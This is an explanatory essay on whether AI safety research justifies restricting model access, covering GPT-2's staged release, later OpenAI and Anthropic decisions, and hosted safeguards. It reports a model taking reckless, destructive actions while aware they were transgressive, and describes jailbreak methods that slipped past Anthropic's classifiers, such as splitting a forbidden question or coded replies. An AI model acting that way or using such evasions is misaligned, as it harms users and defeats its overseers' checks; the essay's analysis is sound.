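# Whether safety research functions as a justification for restricting access to AI models

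## What does it mean to restrict a model on safety grounds?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set by training. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model or alter it, so the organisation that trained it has to decide who gets access and how much. Some developers let anyone download the weights. Others keep them on their own servers and sell use of the model. Some models are available only to approved organisations or never leave the company. A restriction on safety grounds is a limit on access that the developer, or more recently a government, defends by pointing to harm that wider access could cause.

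OpenAI cited safety in 2019 when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, and Anthropic did the same in 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Critics reply that such limits also protect revenue and keep rivals behind. Both sides can be right about the same decision, so the dispute can't be resolved without specifying which danger the limit addresses and what part research played in setting it.

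### Degrees of access

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe how developers restrict access to models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Neither a website nor a programming interface gives users the weights, so "hosted access" can cover both. Staged release is more a process than a level, since the developer widens access in steps and monitors what happens between them. Gating, the selection of users, is a separate choice. Trusted access combines gating with hosted access by giving approved users hosted access to a model that is more capable or less restricted than the public one.

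| Degree of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing, or published results only | Everything, including its own internal use of the model |
| Trusted access | Use of the model on the developer's servers, for approved users | Choose users, monitor them, cut them off, change or retire the model |
| General hosted access | The same for anyone who signs up, usually with more safeguards | Monitor, limit, cut off, change or retire, with less knowledge of who the users are |
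| Open weights | A copy to run and alter | Enforce a licence, if it can find the breach |
| Fully open | The copy, plus the training data and code | The same, though outsiders can now also rebuild the model |

The largest step in the table is from hosted access to open weights. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a host can monitor use, cap it, revoke access, update a safeguard or discontinue the model after release. The host can do none of this to a downloaded copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button". A developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, which is a reason for caution regardless of anyone's motives. Closed models can also leak. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as a hosted model, and Solaiman records that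 the weights leaked 12 days later.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) offers a theory of the options between fully releasing a model and withholding it. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use remotely. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them the information. It requires two sets of controls. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what, for example by having the model refuse some requests or having the developer vet applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its refusals or building a copy that lacks them. Shevlane argues that a developer cannot get the same result by publishing some details and hiding others, because no amount of information enables only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece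 of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a complete version.

An arrangement like this gives the developer power. Shevlane addresses this objection, including the worry that a company selling access has a commercial interest in the rules. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, though this doesn't resolve the objection when the developer alone writes them. He also argues that open release does not spread power in the democratic sense, because it leaves each person free to use a model but gives them no say over how others use it.

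The gradient also doesn't track how many people can use a model in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability from practical access, which depends on resources, ease of use and what the system is good for. It estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors, before the cost of servers. Using a hosted chatbot takes only a web browser. Solaiman's talk on that work, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), gave the example of an attacker who worked through his plan with ChatGPT before blowing up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025. Keeping the weights private preserves the developer's control, but it may do little to reduce the number of ill-intentioned users.

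### Three dangers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the risks of advanced AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. Misuse is when a user instructs the system to cause harm, and misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper sets aside honest mistakes by the system and "structural" harms, which no single person or system causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs.

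Some developers now cite the danger that a strong model helps other companies build strong models faster. Neither scheme gives this danger its own heading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document released with the two models, raises the concern that rivals might build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. The company says it is unsure how severe the risk is.

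Those releases show that different restrictions can address different dangers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anyone can use Fable 5, but separate programs called classifiers screen requests for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, notes that the two will be about equally well aligned, since they are one model. The difference in access must therefore be about misuse. Fable 5 also has a classifier that looks for attempts to develop frontier language models, which addresses acceleration.

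The safety case for restricting outside access to a model depends on the danger. It is direct for misuse, because the people to exclude are the ones who would do harm. It is weaker for misalignment, since a model that acts against its instructions can do so on the developer's own network. Shah and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted insider and limiting what it can reach, but this kind of "access control" limits the model's access to computers, not people's access to the model. For acceleration, the people to exclude are capable engineers at other AI companies. They are also the developer's competitors, so the developer has both safety and business reasons to exclude them.

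Reducing one danger can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. A good alignment result alone is therefore not a reason to release a model widely.

### Which safety work can bear on a release

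Capability tests have the most direct link to access restrictions. A tester gives the model tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Many large developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets the scores, or capability thresholds, that trigger extra protection. According to Shah and colleagues, if the model cannot do the tasks, the developer can argue that no special limits are necessary. If it can, the developer adds safeguards and has a red team, whose job is to attack the system, try to get past them. How well the safeguards hold determines how widely the developer can justify releasing the model.

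Alignment training shapes how a model behaves before the developer decides whether to restrict access to it. Only an assessment of whether that training succeeded can give the developer a reason to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* makes this distinction between "alignment capabilities", which means developing better training methods, and "alignment science", which means trying to find out whether they worked.

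Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is a form of assessment. In that essay, Anthropic hoped it might expose a model that behaves well only because it is playing along with the test, and so give grounds to warn others against deploying it. By June 2026, such evidence had appeared in a release document. The *System Card* reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability work indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic took this evidence into account, still judged the overall alignment risk very low, and released Fable 5 to the public.

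Much safety research has no bearing on who gets access to a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) divides the field into risk assessment, development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and societal resilience. It explicitly ties risk assessment to deployment decisions. Resilience work, such as patching critical software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA, is useful regardless of who holds the weights. A developer that cites "our safety research" to defend a restriction should therefore identify the specific finding that supports it.

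### What "justifies" can mean

The claim that safety research justifies a restriction can mean four things, and each would need its own evidence. In the strong version, a finding changed the decision, and without it the developer would have released the model more widely. In a weaker version, safety was one reason among several. Shevlane reads OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way. The company sold access and kept the weights private partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared uses such as mass-produced disinformation. When reasons are mixed like this, it is hard to say whether safety alone would have been enough, perhaps even for the people who made the decision.

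A developer can also, without lying, cite research to support a decision it has already made on other grounds. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews behavioural economics experiments on "moral wiggle room", in which participants used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while appearing fair. It also reviews work in which people avoided information that would make a preferred choice harder to defend. A company could do something similar by choosing which hazards to test for. A related charge is "safetywashing", which means creating an appearance of safety through disclosures that do not improve it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) raises this charge about the documents that accompany open-weight models, so it is not limited to companies that restrict access.

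Finally, research may supply tools such as classifiers, account monitoring and vetting, which make a restriction workable whatever the reason for it. Having these tools is not evidence that anyone needs to be kept out, because they can also widen access. Anthropic, for example, credits its new classifiers with making a general release of Fable 5 safe.

### Motive and merit

Much of the public argument concerns motive, but motive settles less than people on either side tend to assume. A model that can write working attacks on hospital networks can do so whether or not its owner profits from keeping it private. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's limit on building rival models may be more competitive than protective, and still calls the company's reason legitimate. But a company may be entitled to guard its lead even if its claim about danger is false, so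 calling its reason legitimate doesn't show that the claim is correct.

Self-interest affects how much proof to ask for. In his published notes on *Core Views*, Andy Matuschak complains that Anthropic never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who all stand to gain from going faster. He argues that a claim to resist those incentives needs extended justification. His objection calls for more evidence but leaves open what that evidence would show.

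Honest fear of a model doesn't prove that restricting it improves safety, because people can misjudge the danger or choose a limit that fails to reduce it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

### Five tests

Outsiders can see conduct more easily than motive, and five features of it are worth checking.

*Timing* refers to whether the finding came before the decision. A developer that decides in January and discovers the danger in April cannot have acted on the discovery, though it may have acted on a forecast. Even when the finding came first, the order alone does not show that it caused the decision.

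*Fit* means that the restriction covers the danger and little else. Concern about hacking supports a classifier that detects hacking requests, or limiting access to vetted security firms, but not a ban on competing products. A ban on distillation (training another model on this one's outputs) is a harder case, because distillation could reproduce the hacking skill in a model with no safeguards.

For *cost*, the question is whether the developer lost anything by restricting the model. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who expected companies to publicly deploy even models that can automate AI research most often cited financial pressure, which came up in 10 transcripts. A developer that holds a model back therefore usually gives something up. It may not if scarcity raises the price, or if it lacked the computing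 capacity to sell more access.

*Consistency* requires the developer to apply the rule to its own products and internal use. In response to Anthropic's limit on frontier AI development, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for such work, while everyone else has access. His objection is strong because a developer's own engineers can accelerate AI as well as anyone. It would be much weaker against a limit on hacking, since a company may reasonably trust its own security team but not the public.

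*Expiry* is a stated condition for lifting the restriction. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, prioritized safety research over public release, and began deploying once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. This condition is understandable, but *Core Views* states it after deployment had begun, too late for anyone to hold the company to it.

Suppose a fictional company called Larkfield has always published its models' weights, and rivals host those models for less than it does. In January, its board votes to keep the next model's weights private. In April, a capability test shows that the model can find and exploit flaws in industrial control software. In May, Larkfield announces that it will keep the weights private and let only approved security firms use the model on its servers. It cites the April test for both measures. It promises general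 hosted access once outside testers have tried for 30 days to get past its hacking classifier and failed. Its terms forbid the approved firms to sell anything that competes with Larkfield. The company turns away customers worth a fifth of its expected sales, but its own consulting arm uses the unrestricted model for any client who pays.

The limit on hosted use fits a safety rationale fairly well, because it came after the test, cost Larkfield money, and has a condition for ending it. The list of security firms fits the danger, though the ban on competing products has nothing to do with industrial software. The consulting arm is the worst part, because Larkfield does not screen its own clients the way it screens everyone else's. The decision to keep the weights private fits a safety rationale badly, because the board voted for it three months before the test, it protects the company from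 competition, and no condition would reverse it. On this record, the April finding plausibly caused the limit on hosted use, but Larkfield only cited it to justify keeping the weights private.

Yet keeping the weights private may be the sounder of the two measures. Publishing a file that can attack industrial software would be irreversible, whatever the board's commercial reasons in January. A reader of the May announcement would not know this history and would see one policy with one reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, describes a similar situation among real companies. They often name the mitigations they use but do not show how these relate to the risks they considered, so outsiders struggle to tell why a company adopted a given one.

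## How did safety become a reason to withhold AI models?

OpenAI's founders discussed withholding dangerous technology before they had built any. In November 2015, three weeks before they launched the organisation as a non-profit, Sam Altman emailed his co-founder Elon Musk a plan for its bylaws. Under the plan, OpenAI would need the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In public the founders stressed openness, and in drafts of the launch announcement they promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible.

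On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that open-sourcing AI (letting anyone take and reuse the software) might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who replied by considering a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable very quickly. If that can happen and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, to which Musk replied "Yup".

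OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in March 2024 to answer a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2024). The main text of OpenAI's post cuts Sutskever's sentence short with an ellipsis. In the missing part, he called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". That is a reasonable reading of the missing clause, but it is a criticism of OpenAI's early openness and doesn't settle whether the safety argument for closing is sound.

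OpenAI had nothing to sell in January 2016, so a wish to protect sales can't explain Sutskever's email. The email also required no immediate change, since it postponed any restriction to an unspecified date. Sutskever was reasoning from a hypothetical scenario, and no experiment had shown that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's leaders expected to become less open years before they had any test results to cite.

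By early 2017 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, emailed Musk a commercial argument for secrecy. He wrote that OpenAI could not compete with Google on spending, and that if it kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy each advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and called it exactly right.

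OpenAI released its Charter, a statement of principles, that April. In it, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. OpenAI's leaders had read both the safety and the commercial arguments for publishing less, but the Charter gives only the safety argument. Karpathy was an outsider by then, and his email may not have influenced the text.

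### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The first large test came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

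OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive or fake posts. As evidence, it pointed to the quality of the model's samples and to a version retrained on Amazon reviews that could write a review to match a chosen star rating. It did not report measuring whether readers believed the text or whether software could detect it.

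OpenAI called its decision to restrict GPT-2 an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also quoted its Charter's sentence about publishing less and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example.

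When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It did not adopt staged release, the practice for which people now remember GPT-2, until May, when it switched to releasing successively larger versions. MIT Technology Review described the switch as a revision of the company's stance. That month, OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security research.

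| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.) The scores come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found text from each version. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better samples for that study, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

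OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, but judged this too low for the detector to work alone. It had estimated in August that a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy. If a website screens 100,000 articles, of which GPT-2 wrote 1,000, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text catches 950 of GPT-2's articles and wrongly flags 4,950 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 999 and wrongly flags 99.

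A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied deliberate misuse by fine-tuning GPT-2, or training it a little further, on texts chosen for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each position. The centre also found that automated detectors were not very accurate but could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

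By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse". This is limited reassurance, because the half-size model had been public for less than three months and the full model had not been public at all. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Replication and full release

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates from Brown University, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had given them as free credits. A government could easily afford that, though it would be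 a lot of money for a spammer working alone.

Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. OpenAI said that the model's credibility score was only slightly higher than the already public version's, that there was no strong evidence of misuse, and that the weights would help researchers working on detection. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

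The first reason has a weakness that applies to staged release in general, because a developer that divides a release into enough steps can make each one look minor. The last step looks small, at 0.19 points, because it is measured from a version OpenAI had already released. The step before it, from the May version to the August one, added 0.65 points. A developer therefore also needs to compare the final model with what was available before the first release. The full model scored 0.84 points above the May version, but the table has no score for the February one.

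The timing suggests that research didn't cause the restriction. OpenAI withheld the model in February, and most of the measurements came between May and November. In February it had only a forecast, though a reasonable one. The later findings didn't delay any release either. In the August post announcing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that the Cornell results made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November it knew that people found the text convincing, that extremists could adapt the model and that detection was unreliable, but it still published the weights. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's finding or malicious use could change its plan. Research could therefore have stopped the release, but the findings evidently weren't bad enough.

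The record is mixed on whether withholding GPT-2 hurt OpenAI. OpenAI lost no revenue, because it had no product to withdraw from sale, but it did lose goodwill among researchers. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, explains why. Researchers need the code and weights behind a paper to check its results, and the field expects authors to share them. The publicity, however, may well have helped OpenAI. In March 2019, a month after the announcement, it set up a company to raise outside investment, with a cap on what investors could earn, and a reputation for having built something alarmingly powerful may have appealed to them. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to attract investors, and giving the model away in November would have been an odd way to protect a commercial asset.

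### The critics and the defence

Many language researchers disliked the decision from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who then also led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading fear and hype while making it harder for others to reproduce the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University wrote on his blog that GPT-2 was solid work of a kind many groups were doing. Withholding it made sense only if OpenAI had something the others lacked. The replications largely support Lipton, but they took months, and OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model would buy time.

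Hugh Zhang, then a researcher at Stanford, argued in the online magazine The Gradient that releasing GPT-2 would protect people, since they would learn to distrust text as they had learned to distrust pictures. Photoshop had made it easy to fake photographs, he reasoned, but society coped because everybody knew that Photoshop existed. However, people can learn that a tool exists without having a copy, and OpenAI's announcement had already told the public about GPT-2 and warned them to become more sceptical of online text.

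The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that the comparison with Photoshop fails because fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The main worry was astroturfing, or faking wide public support. Doctoring one photograph takes some effort, whereas a language model can write thousands of different comments that seem to come from thousands of people.

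Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He thought that side had received too little careful attention, but he declined to say whether OpenAI should have released it. He agreed with OpenAI that judging malicious uses takes people from several fields who know the history of such threats.

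In February 2019 OpenAI argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, like those in biotechnology and computer security, and offered GPT-2 as a case study. This is the company's best defence for withholding the model, because it holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. If a field has to learn restraint, it is better to practise on a model that can write fake reviews than on one that can help make a weapon. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, came to accept this argument. In June he announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking with OpenAI staff and others. He reasoned that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that the norms had to exist before then.

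For a while, others followed the example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, declined to release the large GPT-2 model with its chatbot demonstration. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of GROVER, their own text generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model that was the same size as those already public. But nothing stopped people who disagreed with the norm from ignoring it, as the two Brown graduates showed. Shevlane found that attempts to change how researchers share their work had some minor successes but met resistance and moved slowly. He argues that academic science is a weak basis for such rules because researchers who publish a paper have no right to stop others from building on it.

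If the danger turns out to be small, a rehearsal also gives people a reason to discount the next warning. People who remember OpenAI calling GPT-2 too risky to release, and then saw it do little harm, have such a reason. Defending the GPT-2 decision as a rehearsal works only if the audience understands that it is one. OpenAI did call the decision an experiment, but in an adjacent sentence it gave concern about malicious applications as its reason for withholding the model.

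### GPT-3 and the sale of access

In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access through a programming interface, an early example of structured access. It no longer relied on the restraint of other researchers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Shevlane records that developers needed OpenAI's approval to build an application on GPT-3 and had to meet its safety standards.

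In its June 2020 announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Revenue would pay for research, including safety research. Few organisations could have run such a large model themselves, so an interface would let more people use it. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

The third reason is sound, and it addresses a shortcoming of the GPT-2 releases, which OpenAI could not have reversed. But it was still a forecast. OpenAI's most recent evidence on actual misuse came from GPT-2, where it had found nothing serious, and in the announcement it based its case on how hard it was to predict what people would do with the new model. A larger model could well have been more dangerous, but OpenAI did not present a test showing that GPT-3 had passed a threshold of risk that GPT-2 had not.

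Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's financial incentive to withhold its models changed more than its safety argument did. Withholding GPT-2 earned the company nothing, whereas keeping GPT-3's weights private allowed it to charge for the model. In September 2020 it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. The licence is compatible with a fear of disinformation, since Microsoft was an unlikely source of it. But from 2020 OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep weights private, so observers could no longer tell from its conduct which was decisive. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another general-purpose language model until 2025.

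### GPT-4 and the withheld methods

OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model but published the method behind it. By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was selling access to the model and no longer disclosing the method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the training data and the training method. In a single clause, OpenAI attributed these omissions to both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models.

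Those details would have been of little use to a fraudster with a ChatGPT account, so any safety reason for withholding them has to be that they could accelerate AI development. The people who could use them that way are also the company's competitors.

In an interview with The Verge that week, Sutskever said that safety was not yet as salient a reason for being less open as competition, though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been flatly wrong to share its work openly in its early years, and that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But in a 2016 email he had called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being and expected OpenAI to become less open later, so the company was doing in 2023 roughly what he had planned.

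Safety research better explains OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 than its secrecy about how it built the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before launch. Outside experts tried to draw harmful answers from it, and OpenAI used what they found to train the model to refuse such requests. The delay was supported by research and cost the company months of sales. OpenAI cited no finding to justify the secrecy, which protected a lead that had been expensive to build. The company did say that it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure.

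### Anthropic's delay in 2022

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people credited on the original GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. In spring 2022, Anthropic postponed the release of the first Claude. It explained in its March 2023 essay *Core Views* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it thought even demonstrating a frontier model could do so.

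This decision probably cost the developer more than any of the others. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company in the world within weeks, while Anthropic had a chatbot that it was not selling. Anthropic could not have known in the spring how large the market would be, and as a young company it might have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing capacity or an unfinished product. Still, a wish to protect its market position does not easily explain why it gave up the chance to be first.

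Anthropic publicly explained its decision to withhold Claude almost a year after making it and more than three months after ChatGPT's release, which makes the explanation less convincing. The company did not say that tests had shown Claude was too dangerous to release. It used the model for safety research during the delay, which ended because other companies had moved forward.

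## Do safety methods depend on keeping a model closed?

In 2019, OpenAI's main protection against misuse of GPT-2 was to withhold the model's weights. Developers have since built other protections. Some run alongside the model on the developer's servers, and a developer that publishes the weights can't enforce them on copies run elsewhere. Others are trained into the weights, so published copies include them, but anyone with a copy can try to remove them.

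Some safety methods depend on keeping a model's weights private, and others do not. Developers that keep their weights private are therefore only partly right when they say, as they often do, that safety requires it. The same is true of critics who answer that safety research is about how a model behaves and has no bearing on who should have it.

### One request to a hosted model

Suppose someone opens Claude Fable 5 in a web browser and asks for a working attack on a known software flaw. A probe, which is a small calculation on the model's internal activity, checks this exchange, as it does every exchange. If the result looks suspicious, the exchange goes to a classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise offensive hacking. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the answer.

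According to Anthropic's system card, a request made in the web or mobile app then goes to the company's latest Opus model, which is weaker, and the user is notified of the switch. Customers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let Opus answer instead.

A host can also keep records of requests, search a whole account for a pattern that no single message shows, and close the account if it finds one. Fable 5's users, for example, must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as Mowshowitz notes in his review of the system card. Users with a good reason for asking can apply for fewer restrictions, and Anthropic runs verification programmes for security workers and life scientists. These checks matter because a security tester and a criminal may send the same request.

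All of this depends on the request passing through Anthropic's computers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that publishing a classifier along with a model's weights can be valuable, but anyone running the model can trivially switch the classifier off. Companies that host open-weight models can screen requests as Anthropic does, but a user they block can run a private copy or move to a host that doesn't screen requests. Hosted safeguards therefore work against a determined user only if no unguarded copy exists elsewhere.

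### How well the classifiers work

The best-documented hosted safeguards are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules that sets out permitted and restricted topics. A language model generates example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The classifiers are meant to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct answers to a long series of questions and would get little use from a jailbreak that worked only once.

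*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions of a safeguard. The researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built a more practical version, which was not part of that human test. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

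Attackers later found ways around the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes testers who scattered the parts of a forbidden question through a longer harmless text, and others who had the model reply in coded language. The classifier that checked replies didn't have access to the question, so it missed some of these attacks. But getting past the classifier this way could leave an attacker with a much worse assistant. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks.

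Anthropic responded by having one classifier assess the question and reply together, then reduced the computation required by running lighter checks first. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, all designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
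|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and replies | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The compute figures in the last column are relative to the first system's, not to the compute used to run the model. If the first system added about as much as the one in the 2025 paper (23.7%), the newest adds a little under 1%.

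The probe provides the final reduction in computation. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned factor, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In training, it averages over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

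The robustness figures are based on very few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four serious ones in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which is encouraging but could be luck. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All the authors work at Anthropic, which sells the models these classifiers protect.

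### Fable 5's cyber and biology classifiers

With Fable 5, Anthropic applied the same approach to hacking and almost all of biology. This burdened legitimate users much more.

To test hacking, Anthropic used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Without safeguards, the model gained full control of the program in more than half of them. With safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The flag usually came early, but after the model had begun work.

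Unlike anyone in that test, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tried to avoid detection. Within a few hours they could get answers to single questions about attacking software. After roughly two more days their method sometimes worked for several steps of an automated attack, but they couldn't reliably complete a long one. The institute stressed that these were interim results from a compressed test, and that the time taken did not show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

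Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. It planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. This plan works only for a hosted model, because an update doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

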